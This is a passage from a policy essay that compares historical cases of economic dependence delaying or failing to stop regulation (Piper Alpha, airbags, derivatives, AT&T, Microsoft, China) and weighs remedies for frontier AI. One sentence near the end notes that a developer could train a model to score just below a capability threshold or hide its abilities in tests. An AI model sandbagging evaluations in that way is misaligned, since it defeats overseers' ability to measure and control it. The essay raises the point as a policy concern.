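*The Other Price of Britain's Oil* (Carson, 1982) compared the industry's accident record with the history of its regulation. By then just over 100 workers had died. Carson estimated that an offshore worker in the mid-1970s was about eleven times as likely to be killed at work as a construction worker, and nine times as likely as a miner. He warned that the official statistics were incomplete. A single accident can also change the death rate a lot when the workforce is small.

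The industry tended to blame the deaths on a hostile sea and new technology. Carson found that many of them had ordinary causes, such as falls and accidents with cranes, which British safety law had dealt with on land for decades. He attributed the gap between offshore and onshore regulation to a "political economy of speed". The government needed the oil quickly, so companies could bargain for light regulation without threatening to leave. He pointed out that nineteenth-century factory owners had similarly argued that enforcement would damage the economy and that only people who understood the machinery should be in charge of safety.

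Carson's explanation fits the way Britain organized offshore safety. Like the Minerals Management Service in the United States, Britain's Department of Energy had a dual mandate, in its case to get the oil out and to inspect the platforms. In 1980 a government committee recommended leaving safety with the department, but the committee's two trade union members dissented and wanted the independent Health and Safety Executive to take over.

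On July 6, 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform started a pump without knowing that another shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Managers on two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline, which fed the fire. Gas pipelines then burst. The disaster killed 167 people. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found such inspections so superficial that they revealed little about how well the company managed safety.

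Cullen's report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. It moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive in 1991. Under regulations made in 1992, an operator could not run an installation unless the regulator had accepted its "safety case", a document that identifies the major hazards and explains how the operator controls them. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the American offshore regulator came under pressure to copy this system, according to *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011).

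It is hard to tell whether the fire or Britain's lower dependence on oil revenue made reform possible. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and by 1990–91 North Sea revenue had fallen to about £2.3 billion, less than a fifth of its peak. Britain therefore had much less revenue to lose when it imposed its strictest offshore rules. But a disaster of that size might have forced the same reforms in 1985, before prices fell.

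Carson published his argument six years before the Piper Alpha fire, so he did not invent it to explain the fire. The argument's weakness is that no well-known document shows a British minister rejecting a particular safeguard to protect the economy. A shortage of inspectors and the department's deference to the companies' technical knowledge could have produced much the same record.

### Airbags, Nixon and Reagan

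In 1971 the US Department of Transportation planned to require "passive restraints" in all cars made after August 15, 1973. These are devices, such as airbags, that protect people in a crash even if they have not fastened a seat belt. Frontline's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002) reproduces the White House papers on the plan, including the department's estimates. The department expected airbags to cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year by 1976. In their tenth year, when nearly every car had them, it expected them to prevent 5,500 deaths and 200,000 disabling injuries. That comes to between $270,000 and $360,000 per life saved, even without counting the injuries prevented.

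President Richard Nixon discussed the plan on April 27, 1971, with Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, the chairman and the president of the Ford Motor Company. Nixon secretly taped the meeting, and archivists later transcribed the tape because of a court order in a lawsuit against General Motors, according to the Nixon Library's *Automobile Safety and Air Bag Transcript*. Few other sources show so directly how an industry used its economic weight to argue to a president against a safety rule.

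Ford said his real concern was "the economy of the United States", according to the transcript in Frontline's *Rollover*. He said that the car industry, with its suppliers and dealers, made up about a sixth of the country's gross national product. Carmaking alone made up much less, so Ford was using the broadest available count, as David Sacks did with his 75% figure for AI. Iacocca came closer to estimating the effect of the rules themselves. He predicted that inflation, safety rules and emission rules together would raise the price of Ford's cheapest car from $1,919 to nearly $3,000 by 1975, and that buyers would turn to Japanese cars. The department expected airbags to account for at most $200 of such an increase.

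Nixon agreed that the issue went beyond the Transportation Department because it involved "the health of the economy" and America's competitive position. He promised not to judge the airbag rule until he had heard the other side. Three days later his aide John Ehrlichman phoned Transportation Secretary John Volpe and told him the president wanted the order suspended.

The tape proves that Nixon heard the dependence argument and repeated it, but not that it changed his mind. Before Ford made his case, Nixon described his own views as "extremely pro-business" and said that his administration was fighting "a delaying action" against many such rules. He also called environmentalists and consumer advocates "enemies of the system". A briefing note written five days before the meeting had already advised him that the department should not issue any rule without the industry's agreement.

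Ehrlichman gave Volpe two reasons for the suspension: the industry had shown that airbags were a bad idea, and its leaders were "basically our friends". Neither reason was the state of the economy. In May he asked a colleague to make sure the carmakers knew that Nixon had personally ordered the change. Ehrlichman later testified that the purpose was to get a political contribution from Ford, which is an example of instrumental power. According to a White House memo written on the day of the phone call, General Motors and Chrysler had agreed to the rule. Instrumental power would also explain why Ford's objections still mattered so much. The economy's dependence on the industry as a whole gave Nixon no obvious reason to prefer Ford's opinion to that of General Motors, which was larger.

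The revised rule postponed the passive restraint requirement by two years, one of many delays. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counted about 60 official notices in which the government imposed, changed or withdrew the requirement. Drivers' resistance was part of the reason. Most carmakers responded to the temporary rules with a device that stopped a car from starting until the occupants had fastened their belts. It was so unpopular that Congress banned any such requirement in 1974. Two years later another transportation secretary suspended the passive restraint rule because he expected similar resistance, even though he thought the technology was affordable. His successor under President Jimmy Carter restored it, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year.

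By then American carmakers were in serious trouble. In a statement on April 6, 1981 (Reagan Library, 1981), President Ronald Reagan cited 500,000 layoffs in car-related industries and a loss of $4.3 billion in one year. He called the industry "vital to our nation's economy" and proposed relaxing safety and emission rules, which he said would save companies and consumers over $9 billion in five years. *US seeks letup to aid Detroit*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that the package included a review of the passive restraint rule. The government had already reopened the rule in February, citing the industry's difficulties, and withdrew it later that year.

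Carter, Reagan's predecessor, faced much the same slump. In 1980 he promised changes to planned regulations that would give carmakers about $500 million in extra cash, according to remarks published by The American Presidency Project. But his administration kept the passive restraint rule and was still defending its benefits that July. This suggests that a struggling industry can get concessions from either party, but that a president's attitude to regulation affects which protections the government drops.

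Insurance companies, which pay when people are hurt, sued to restore the rule. In June 1983 the Supreme Court decided that the withdrawal had been "arbitrary and capricious". The agency had argued that the rule would now achieve little, because carmakers planned to meet it with automatic belts that people could detach. All nine justices agreed that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags instead. The government then issued a new rule, which phased in passive restraints over four years from September 1986, according to the U.S. Justice Department. In 1991 Congress made airbags compulsory in cars from the 1998 model year.

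Delaying a safety device by 13 years eventually loses 13 years of its full benefit. In 1980 the government expected passive restraints to save 9,000 lives a year, so the delay would have led to about 117,000 deaths. That estimate was too optimistic. By the government's later count, frontal airbags saved about 2,800 lives in 2017, which would reduce the total to about 36,000. Even this may be too high, because airbags built in the 1970s might have worked less well, and early models did kill some children and small adults. At 2,800 lives a year, the two years after Nixon's meeting would account for about 5,600 deaths.

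The courts could help only because a law Congress passed in 1966 required the department to set car safety standards, and the department had already issued one. White wrote that an agency needs to give more reasons for revoking a rule than for never making one. No comparable law covers frontier AI, so an insurer or a victims' group would have little basis to sue if a president declined to act.

### Derivatives from 1998 to 2000

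A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a currency or a loan. Companies trade some derivatives on public exchanges and negotiate others privately, or "over the counter". The danger was that a firm that had sold too many of these contracts might be unable to pay, and its losses could spread to the banks and funds that had bought them.

In 1998 Brooksley Born headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency that regulated exchange-traded derivatives. She wanted to ask the public whether private derivatives contracts needed more oversight. The Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes handwritten notes of a meeting that April at which other senior officials tried to stop her. According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said that the financial community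 was "petrified" and that her plan would create uncertainty over trillions of dollars in transactions. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, worried that the business could move to London. It isn't clear who took the notes or how exact the wording is.

Born published her questions on May 7. She proposed no new rules, but on the same day Rubin, Greenspan and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission announced that they had "grave concerns". They then asked Congress to temporarily bar her agency from making any rules on the subject. Born told senators that her commission had significant concerns about this plan (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998).

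At the same hearing, Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, made the economic case for it. In *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, he argued that derivatives help companies insure against changes in prices and interest rates, so a disruption would reduce investment far beyond Wall Street. He put the market's "notional value" at around $26 trillion, nearly three times a year's US GDP. But notional value greatly exaggerates the money at stake. Suppose two companies agree to exchange interest payments on $100 million for a year, one at a fixed 5% and the other at a variable rate that turns out to be 6%. The notional value is $100 million, but only $1 million changes hands.

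Summers's evidence of harm was also thin. He mentioned agricultural businesses that could no longer get some contracts, companies reconsidering deals in their own shares, and a software firm that had reportedly chosen Britain. He did not estimate the effect on jobs or growth. Officials therefore inferred the country's dependence on this market largely from what the industry told them.

His legal argument was stronger. If Born's agency had authority over these contracts, they might count as futures, and the law required some kinds of futures to trade on an exchange. Existing private contracts of those kinds could then have been illegal and unenforceable. Merely asking whether the agency had authority could therefore do damage, much as companies may postpone investment when they expect a tax. But Sarah Rosen, an adviser in Clinton's White House, objected in an internal email that this reasoning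 would rule out ever discussing the regulation of any market. She added that, without a better justification, the Treasury seemed to want "to protect the traders from regulation".

The industry also lobbied hard. The U.S. Treasury told Congress in July that it had negotiated compromise wording with companies that wanted a broader law. According to Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, Summers reportedly phoned Born and said 13 bankers in his office predicted the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead. Rubin later said he had not opposed regulation, but that the industry's opposition had been insurmountable. Born thought some of her opponents sincerely believed in free markets and others wanted to please the big banks.

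In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had made huge bets with derivatives, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve arranged a $3.6 billion private rescue. In testimony published by the CFTC (1998), Born told Congress on October 1 that there was "an immediate and pressing need" to look for gaps in regulation. Later that month Congress and President Bill Clinton barred her agency from acting for six months. In December 2000 Clinton signed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which exempted most of the private derivatives market from regulation.

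The notional value of these contracts worldwide rose from $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. The insurer AIG had sold protection on $79 billion of mortgage-related investments, and the government had to rescue it when those investments lost value. The official crisis commission, which included Born, called the 2000 law a key turning point leading to the crisis. It is uncertain how much her proposal would have prevented, because she had only asked questions and the kind of contract that ruined AIG was still rare in 1998. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 finally required most standard contracts to go through central clearing houses, which collect security against losses.

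Because the danger was economic, dependence also gave officials a reason to regulate. But at the April meeting, Rubin and Greenspan mostly discussed the immediate harm that regulation might do. Rosen asked what would happen if a pension fund lost heavily while the government was still studying the issue. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that dependence on AI will make officials more careful, although a financial loss is easier to underestimate than a threat to life.

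### Pollution enforcement at steel plants

Comparing many plants can show how much dependence matters on average, which stories about single industries can't. In *Enforcement of Pollution Regulations in a Declining Industry*, Deily and Gray (1989) compared 49 American steel plants between 1977 and 1986. All faced increasingly strict national air pollution rules, but some were much more important to local employment than others. The industry was shrinking, and 21 of the plants had closed by the end of 1987.

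The economists had to deal with influence in both directions. Inspectors might go easy on a plant that was about to close, but strict inspectors might also cause a closure. They separated the two effects in three steps:

1. They predicted how likely each plant was to close from facts such as its location, size, products and the age of its equipment.
2. They used these predictions, and not the actual closures, to help explain how many enforcement actions the plant received each year. These actions included inspections, notices of violation and penalties.
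3. They measured the plant's importance as its workforce relative to total employment in the county. They also allowed for its emissions, the cost of cleaning it up and how active regulators were in the rest of the state.

A plant whose workforce was 10% larger relative to the county's received 2.2% fewer enforcement actions. If this relationship holds for larger differences, a plant with twice the share of local jobs would receive about 14% fewer actions, and one with ten times the share about 40% fewer. Plants that emitted 10% more pollution received 2.1% more actions, so a plant with twice another's share of local jobs and twice its emissions would receive about the same number of actions.

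Each 10-percentage-point increase in the risk of closure also reduced enforcement by 5%. That effect appeared only in counties with unemployment above 7.2%, which makes sense if regulators were worried about workers who would struggle to find new jobs. But on average, plants in counties with high unemployment received more enforcement. Deily and Gray suggested that these counties might also have been more populated or more polluted, so cleaner air would have been worth more there.

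A later study by Gray and Deily (1996) found that steel plants complied more with pollution rules when regulators enforced them more. This makes it less likely that managers at important plants cooperated without enforcement actions, which could have made it harmless to take fewer of them. *Enforcement of pollution regulations in a declining industry* (Deily and Gray, 1991), the journal version of the original study, used a simpler model and reached the same main conclusion.

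This is the best evidence here that dependence weakens regulation, but the effect was modest and involved weaker enforcement, not a refusal to make rules. State agencies worried about a local employer also did much of the enforcement. AI companies employ few people relative to their stock market value, and a president is more likely to worry about share prices than about layoffs in one county.

The steel industry and the car industry that Reagan rescued were also both in decline. Fred Block's view that a depression weakens investors' veto may hold for a collapse of the whole economy. But the American examples suggest that officials become more lenient when a single industry is in trouble, because jobs and companies are visibly at risk. A crash in AI shares might therefore make a president less willing to regulate the industry, unless an AI disaster had caused the crash.

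### What the choice of cases leaves out

This section includes all four cases because a rule came late, so they can't show how often dependence delays rules. Suppose governments were slow to regulate half of all dangerous industries, regardless of size. Anyone who searched for delays in large industries would still find plenty of examples, and in most of them a minister would have talked about jobs. Small industries have also escaped regulation for a long time. Asbestos was never a large part of the American or British economy, yet both governments let companies sell it for decades after doctors had linked it to fatal lung disease.

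Hindsight also biases the selection of these cases. Mercury, weak platform inspections and unregulated derivatives all proved at least as dangerous as critics had warned. Hardly anybody writes a history of a delay when the warning proved false. Officials judging a new danger don't know whether the warning is true, so the harm from waiting in these cases can't be taken as the expected harm from waiting to regulate AI.

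Lobbying is the strongest alternative explanation for the two American cases. Ford met privately with the president, and the banks were negotiating the wording of a law with the Treasury. But both made the economy their main argument, so their access may have worked because officials already feared the consequences of a rule. Scientific doubt matters more in the Minamata case, at least until 1962. In Britain and the United States, officials also relied heavily on industry experts, who knew more than regulators about drilling, airbags and swaps.

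Comparisons within a case avoid some of these problems. Shizuoka banned poisonous shellfish but Kumamoto would not ban poisonous fish, and Carter kept a car safety rule that Reagan withdrew in the same slump. The Japanese comparison supports the claim that economic dependence delays safety rules, while the American one suggests that a president's beliefs can matter more than dependence. A fuller test has to include governments that regulated an important industry despite the cost.

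## When governments regulated a dominant industry anyway

The four cases below show that governments sometimes sue, break up or restrict the most valuable companies in their economies even though investors lose money. None of the cases closely resembles AI safety regulation. The AT&T and Microsoft cases were about competition, not safety. The Dodd-Frank Act followed a financial crisis. China's campaign against its internet companies mixed competition with data security and financial risk, and the government eased it when growth weakened, as the dependence claim predicts.

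| Case | Weight at the time | Market loss | Who decided | Did the policy last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1974–84 | Nearly a million jobs, 3.5% of large companies' assets | No notable fall | Antitrust officials and a judge | Yes, though many of the pieces later merged |
| Microsoft, 1998–2001 | 4–5% of the S&P 500 | $80 billion in a day | Antitrust officials, states and judges | The main finding did, the break-up order did not |
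| Dodd-Frank, 2010 | Financial firms were about a sixth of the S&P 500 | About 3% of bank share prices | Congress and President Obama | Mostly, but Congress loosened it in 2018 |
| China's internet companies, from 2020 | Three companies were over 38% of a major index | Over $1 trillion in less than three years | The Communist Party leadership | It eased in 2022–23 and partly resumed in 2026 |

### The break-up of AT&T

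AT&T once provided most of America's telephone service and made most of its telephones. American Heritage's *Breaking the Connection* puts AT&T's assets at $150 billion at the end of 1983, or 3.5% of the combined assets of the 500 largest US companies. AT&T employed nearly a million people, about 1% of all American workers, and had more than three million shareholders.

The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974, under President Gerald Ford. It accused the company of using its control of local lines to hold back rivals that sold long-distance calls and equipment. The trial began in January 1981, days before Ronald Reagan became president, and several of his cabinet members wanted to end it. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* describes their arguments, which resemble those against regulating AI. The Defense Department said a break-up would harm national security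 by disrupting military communications. Commerce Department officials thought the country needed an intact AT&T to reduce the trade deficit as Japan's telecommunications industry grew. A task force from several departments, but not Justice, formally recommended that Reagan order the case dropped.

Reagan let William Baxter, a former law professor who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, decide whether to continue the case against AT&T. Baxter continued it because he feared AT&T would use its steady profits from local calls to undercut rivals in other markets. His two superiors had recused themselves over conflicts of interest, according to History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement*. The attorney general nevertheless backed him, mainly because he resented other departments' interference. Baxter had no legal independence from the president, and the case survived because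 Reagan chose not to overrule him.

In September 1981 Judge Harold Greene refused to dismiss the government's antitrust case against AT&T and wrote that the evidence so far showed the company had broken the law in several ways. AT&T settled four months later. It agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies, which held about three-quarters of its assets, and in return the government let it enter the computer business.

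Histories of the case do not mention a market crash. Investors had little reason to panic because they kept their AT&T shares and also received shares in the seven regional companies that took over local service. Some brokers set up funds that held shares in all the new companies. Most newspapers described the settlement as a victory for AT&T, which had kept its most profitable businesses.

The break-up of AT&T took effect on January 1, 1984. Local customers paid more and became less satisfied with the service. Several of the regional companies later merged, and one of them bought AT&T for $16 billion in 2005, but the national monopoly did not return.

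On the day of the AT&T settlement, Baxter also dropped a 13-year-old antitrust suit against IBM, the dominant computer company. *AT&T and IBM*, a commentary on the two decisions, warned that the best defence against such suits might be "delay and political good fortune". Because one appointee could save one case and end another, AT&T is a weak precedent for relying on officials' independence.

### Microsoft at the top of the dot-com boom

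In May 1998 the Justice Department and 20 states sued Microsoft for using its dominance in computer operating systems to hold back a rival web browser, Netscape. The court ruled at a bad time for investors, after the Nasdaq Composite had peaked on March 10, 2000. At the end of that month Microsoft was worth $553 billion, between 4% and 5% of the S&P 500.

Settlement talks in the Microsoft antitrust case collapsed on Saturday, April 1, 2000. On Monday Microsoft's shares fell 14.5%, cutting its market value by about $80 billion (AP, *Microsoft's Market Value Drops $80B*). The Nasdaq fell 7.6% (Ulick (2000), *Nasdaq sinks 350 points*). After the market closed, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. Joel Klein, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Bill Clinton, welcomed the ruling the same day and said it would "stimulate competition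 and innovation" (Klein (2000), *Statement by Assistant Attorney General Joel I. Klein*).

Some commentators blamed the government for the wider fall. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2000) noted that the network equipment maker Cisco had lost $30 billion on the same day, although the ruling did not mention it. The article concluded that investors now expected the government to go after other companies too. InternetNews' *Market Misses Point About Microsoft Ruling* found the sell-off puzzling, since dozens of Nasdaq companies competed with Microsoft and stood to gain. But the Nasdaq had already fallen in four of the previous five sessions, and many investors thought technology shares were too expensive. It is therefore hard to say how much of Monday's fall the case caused, and even harder to blame it for the long crash that followed.

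The rest of the market rose as investors moved money into banks, retailers and drug companies, and the S&P 500 gained 0.5% that day even though one of its largest members had lost a seventh of its value. A similar fall in AI stocks would be much harder to offset. If the AI companies in Bianco's broad count fell by 14.5%, they would pull the index down by about 7%, and the other companies would have to rise by almost 14% to make up for it. A president who watches the S&P 500 therefore has more to fear from a case against the AI industry than Clinton had from the case against Microsoft.

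In June 2000 Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies. A year later an appeals court upheld his main finding, that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly, but threw out the break-up order. In September 2001 the Justice Department, now under President George W. Bush, said it would no longer seek a break-up. By then the Nasdaq had lost about two-thirds of its value and the economy was in recession.

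The department's retreat fits the dependence claim, but Bush was also more sceptical of the case than Clinton, and the appeals court had made a break-up much harder to win. In November 2001 the department settled for limits on how Microsoft could treat computer makers and rival software companies. Nine of the states rejected the settlement and continued in court, with little success. The states' involvement made the case harder to stop, because a president can end a federal case but cannot make a state's attorney general drop one.

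### The Dodd-Frank Act

Financial companies made up more than a fifth of the S&P 500 before the 2008 crisis and about a sixth when President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. The act gave regulators more power over large banks, required plans for winding them up if they failed, and moved most standard derivatives into clearing houses. Its best-known part, the Volcker rule, limits banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds.

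Schäfer, Schnabel and Weder di Mauro (2013), in *Financial Sector Reform After the Crisis*, used an event study to measure how investors reacted to reform news that led the front page of a major newspaper. Across all these events, US bank shares lost about 3 percentage points beyond what the wider market explained. Investment banks and the largest banks lost more than the others. If bank shares make up one-sixth of the S&P 500, the 3-point loss lowers the index by about 0.5%, roughly a fifth of the effect of a 5% fall in AI shares today.

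Bank shares fell sharply when Obama announced the Volcker rule, but the fall was not statistically significant once adjusted for the wider market. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the banks may have dragged the whole market down, in which case the adjustment would hide part of the rule's effect. This problem would be worse in an event study of AI shares.

Part of the loss was a sign that the act was working. The annual price of insuring the banks' debt against default rose by more than 0.35 percentage points, or over $35,000 for each $10 million of debt. Schäfer and colleagues interpret this as evidence that investors had become less sure the government would rescue a failing bank. The banks' shareholders had benefited from the expectation of a rescue at taxpayers' expense. If AI developers currently avoid paying for some of the harm they cause, a liability law could similarly lower their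 share prices by shifting that cost to them, even if the law cost society nothing overall. An official who judged the law by share prices would then mistake a transfer of costs for economic damage.

Other studies disagree about the size of the reaction. *An Event Study Analysis of Too-Big-to-Fail After the Dodd-Frank Act* (Allen, Cyree and colleagues) found very little response among the largest banks. *Systematically Important Banks and Increased Capital Requirements in the Dodd-Frank Era* (2016) found that bank shares fell on news of higher capital requirements but recovered within about three days. If such quick recoveries are typical, an official who waited a week before reacting to a market fall would abandon fewer rules.

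Congress sent Obama the bill because the industry had already caused a disaster. Banks had needed public money, unemployment was above 9%, and voters were angry. The banks still had some influence over the details. Negotiators in Congress let them invest up to 3% of their capital in hedge funds and private equity, and bank shares recovered part of their losses. Turk and Swicegood's *Assessing The Markets Reaction To The Dodd-Frank Act* also found that share prices rose when legislators weakened provisions that investors considered too strict.

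Most of the act is still in force, but its protections weakened as memories of the crisis faded. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had just over $200 billion, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve partly blamed weaker rules and supervision in its own review of the failure.

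### China's campaign against its internet companies

In 2020, China's internet companies had a weight in the MSCI China share index similar to that of AI companies in the S&P 500 today. Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan alone made up more than 38% of the index, which many foreign funds follow, in September of that year (Ren 2020, *You think FAANG is distorting the S&P?*). In *Agility Over Stability*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang (2022) cites an estimate that the digital economy made up nearly 40% of China's GDP. Like David Sacks's 75% figure for AI, that estimate is based on a very broad definition, and the internet companies' own share of GDP was much smaller.

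This importance protected the companies for years. Zhang argues that Chinese regulators avoided strong action because the leadership wanted growth and innovation from the industry. The companies lobbied the leadership directly, while censorship muted public complaints. Regulators who saw problems had little reason to report them, so the leadership found out late and then overreacted. If she is right, dependence delayed regulation in China too, until the leadership decided that waiting was riskier than acting.

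In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted what would have been the world's largest share sale, by Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group, two days before it was due. In March 2021, President Xi Jinping chaired a meeting that ordered closer supervision of internet companies and a crackdown on monopolies (Huang (2021), in *China President Xi Jinping singles out 'platform' companies*). The antitrust authority fined Alibaba and Meituan a total of $3.3 billion that year. In July, another agency began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its New York listing.

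By July 2023, five of China's largest internet companies had lost about $1.1 trillion in value, and their share prices had fallen by 40% to 71% (ThePrint's *Beijing's regulatory crackdown wipes over $1 trillion off Chinese tech giants*). Broader estimates put the losses at up to $2 trillion. The losses were due partly to the regulatory campaign and partly to China's strict Covid lockdowns, its property slump, and US threats to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges.

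Three things made the losses easier for the government to accept. Alibaba and Tencent traded in Hong Kong or New York, and their largest shareholders were foreign companies, so the fall probably hurt Chinese households much less than a similar fall in AI shares would hurt American ones. The campaign also spared industries the government wanted to expand. Robotics, biotechnology and corporate software were barely affected, according to The Wire China (2023). Finally, China's leaders did not have to face voters or persuade a court.

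The Chinese government began to retreat from its campaign against internet companies when the economy weakened. On March 16, 2022, after Hong Kong's main share index fell about 10% in two trading days, a committee led by Vice-Premier Liu He promised to support the market. It told officials to finish their "rectification" of the companies as soon as possible and to be cautious about policies that could slow the economy. Officials would also have to coordinate with financial regulators before introducing any policy with a large effect on share prices (Xinhua's *State Council committee stresses economic, financial stability* (2022)). The Hong Kong index rose 9% that day (China Daily's *Govt pledges measures to boost growth* (2022)).

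Chinese officials softened a policy immediately after a market fall and announced that they would consider share prices before adopting new policies. This is unusually direct evidence that economic dependence makes governments less willing to regulate. But some analysts quoted by Fortune (2022) saw only a modest correction to the policy, or an attempt to raise share prices with empty words. They were partly right, because regulators still fined Didi about $1.2 billion in July 2022.

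The easing continued as growth slowed to 3% in 2022, well below the government's target of about 5.5%. In June the government cited jobs as a reason to support the companies (Fan and Liu 2022, *Support welcomed for platform economy*). A year later the state planning agency praised their investments in new technology, according to China Briefing's *China Signals Support for Platform Companies Amid Easing 'Tech Crackdown'*. Despite this support, Alibaba and Tencent were still trading far below their peaks in September 2024 (BNN Bloomberg 2024), which suggests that a government cannot count on a policy reversal to undo the market damage.

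Enforcement has since returned in a narrower form. In July 2026 the antitrust authority ordered the travel company Trip.com to pay 5.18 billion yuan, about $760 million, for forcing hotels into exclusive deals and controlling their prices (Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026)). In September, while the economy was slowing again, regulators opened investigations into units of Meituan and Alibaba (The Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026)). A weak economy therefore does not stop all regulation in China. But these cases are much less costly to investors than the earlier campaign was, and the government may expect more competition to help consumer spending.

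### Which conditions made the difference?

Five features might explain why these governments acted while others delayed. The table compares the four cases with the delays over Minamata, airbags and derivatives.

| Condition | Cases where regulation went ahead | Delays that happened despite it |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator had some distance from the president | AT&T, Microsoft | Derivatives |
| Courts could decide the outcome | AT&T, Microsoft | Airbags, at first |
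| A disaster had already happened | Dodd-Frank | Minamata |
| The industry was divided | AT&T, Microsoft | Airbags |
| The measure largely spared total output | AT&T, Microsoft, Dodd-Frank and, to a lesser degree, China | The proposed fish ban at Minamata |

None of these conditions was enough on its own. Brooksley Born's agency was legally more independent than Baxter's division, yet Congress stopped it from regulating derivatives. General Motors was more willing than Ford to accept airbags, but Nixon's White House still had the rule suspended. A ban on selling poisoned fish would not have reduced Chisso's production, but officials still refused to impose it.

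The most common feature of the successful cases is that regulation left the industry's output mostly intact. AT&T's successors went on connecting calls, Microsoft went on selling software, and the banks kept most of their business. China's campaign damaged its industry the most, and it was also the clearest case of a government easing off for economic reasons. This fits the idea that dependence mainly blocks costly rules. But there are only four cases, and all of them are in this section because the government acted.

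A disaster seems most likely to lead to regulation when its cause is hard to deny. The 2008 crisis and the Piper Alpha fire both led to major reforms within about four years. But at Minamata, Chisso could dispute the cause of the disease for over a decade. An AI disaster could resemble Minamata if investigators could not tell which model contributed to it, or whether the model gave criminals anything they could not have found elsewhere.

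The AT&T and Microsoft cases could go to court because the Sherman Act of 1890 already existed. Officials did not have to persuade Congress to pass a law against two of the country's most important companies. Rivals also gave evidence and put pressure on the government, and one of them, the phone company MCI, brought its own suit against AT&T. Companies are divided over frontier AI too, but they have no comparable safety law to invoke.

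Courts can also slow regulation. In 1972 an appeals court suspended the airbag rule because the government had not specified its crash-test dummy precisely enough. AT&T's break-up came more than nine years after the government sued, and a frontier AI model released at the start of such a case would be long out of date by the end.

### Separating promotion from safety

One remedy is to give safety decisions to a body with no duty to promote the industry or earn money from it. Britain's offshore reforms after Piper Alpha and the break-up of the Minerals Management Service both did this. For AI, the government could move the Center for AI Standards and Innovation out of the Commerce Department, which also manages the government's stake in Intel and promotes American exports.

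The AT&T case gives some support to the idea that the outcome depends on which department is in charge. The Commerce and Defense Departments wanted to protect the company, while the Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law, continued the case. If the Commerce Department had been in charge of antitrust suits, AT&T might not have been broken up.

But as Born's case shows, separation does not protect a regulator from the president or Congress, who have the most reason to fear a slump. A fixed term may not help much either. In 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed a president to remove them only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. A separate agency would probably resist pressure from the Commerce Department better than pressure from the White House.

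### Compulsory divestment

Congress could require senior officials, including the president, to sell their AI shares and any funds that invest heavily in them. It could also require the government to sell its Intel shares. The AT&T case shows why conflict-of-interest rules can matter. Two senior officials stepped aside, and the decision went to someone with strong views about the law and no known stake in the company. We can't know what his superiors would have decided.

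Most of the pressure against regulation would remain even if officials divested completely. An official who moved $1 million from an index fund into government bonds would no longer lose $24,000 when AI shares fell by 5%, but households would still lose about $1 trillion, and voters could still blame the president. Slower growth and falling employment are also enough to explain the retreat in China, without considering officials' own investments.

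Divestment also has practical drawbacks. It would bar officials from owning ordinary index funds, which could make recruitment harder, and a law that bound the president might face a constitutional challenge. It is still worth considering for officials who handle export licences or investigations of individual companies, because a personal stake could matter most in those decisions.

### Rules that start automatically

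Congress could set duties in advance that take effect when a model reaches a measured level of capability or a serious incident occurs. For example, a developer whose model gave substantial help with biological weapons in a standard test might have to stop its release until an outside auditor approved the safeguards. The president would then not have to choose between safety and share prices when that choice was hardest.

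Banking law already contains such triggers. Under the original Dodd-Frank Act, a bank with at least $50 billion in assets faced stricter supervision whether or not officials thought it was dangerous. A 1991 law requires regulators to intervene when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels.

A trigger would spread out the market loss only a little. Suppose investors think there is a 20% chance that a model will trigger a rule that lowers AI share prices by 10%. The shares should fall by about 2% when Congress passes the law and by another 8% if a model triggers the rule. The president could still face a large fall and demand that Congress suspend the rule. Congress took a milder step of this kind in 2018, when it raised the banking threshold.

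The greatest weakness of automatic rules is measurement. A bank's assets are fairly easy to count, but an AI developer could train a model to score just below a capability threshold or fail to bring out its full abilities in the test. Triggers based on incidents would take effect only after something had gone wrong, and they would give companies a reason to hide incidents, as Chisso hid the results of its experiment on a cat. Bank capital rules had a similar problem with timing in the 2008 crisis, because a bank's capital often falls only after its other troubles have become serious. An automatic rule therefore needs independent testers with access to the models, and penalties for concealment that cost companies more than complying would.

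Despite these problems, automatic rules are the remedy that best fits the history of AT&T and Microsoft. Officials could act against both companies because Congress had passed the necessary law long before either became so valuable. It is already late to do this for AI, but a law passed now would still come before any further growth in the industry's economic importance.

### Phasing rules in

Phasing in a regulation gives companies time to adapt and investors time to move their money. AT&T had two years between its settlement and its break-up, and US banks had until 2015 to comply with most of the Volcker rule. A testing law for AI could start with reporting, add outside audits a year later, and let the government block releases only after testers had some experience.

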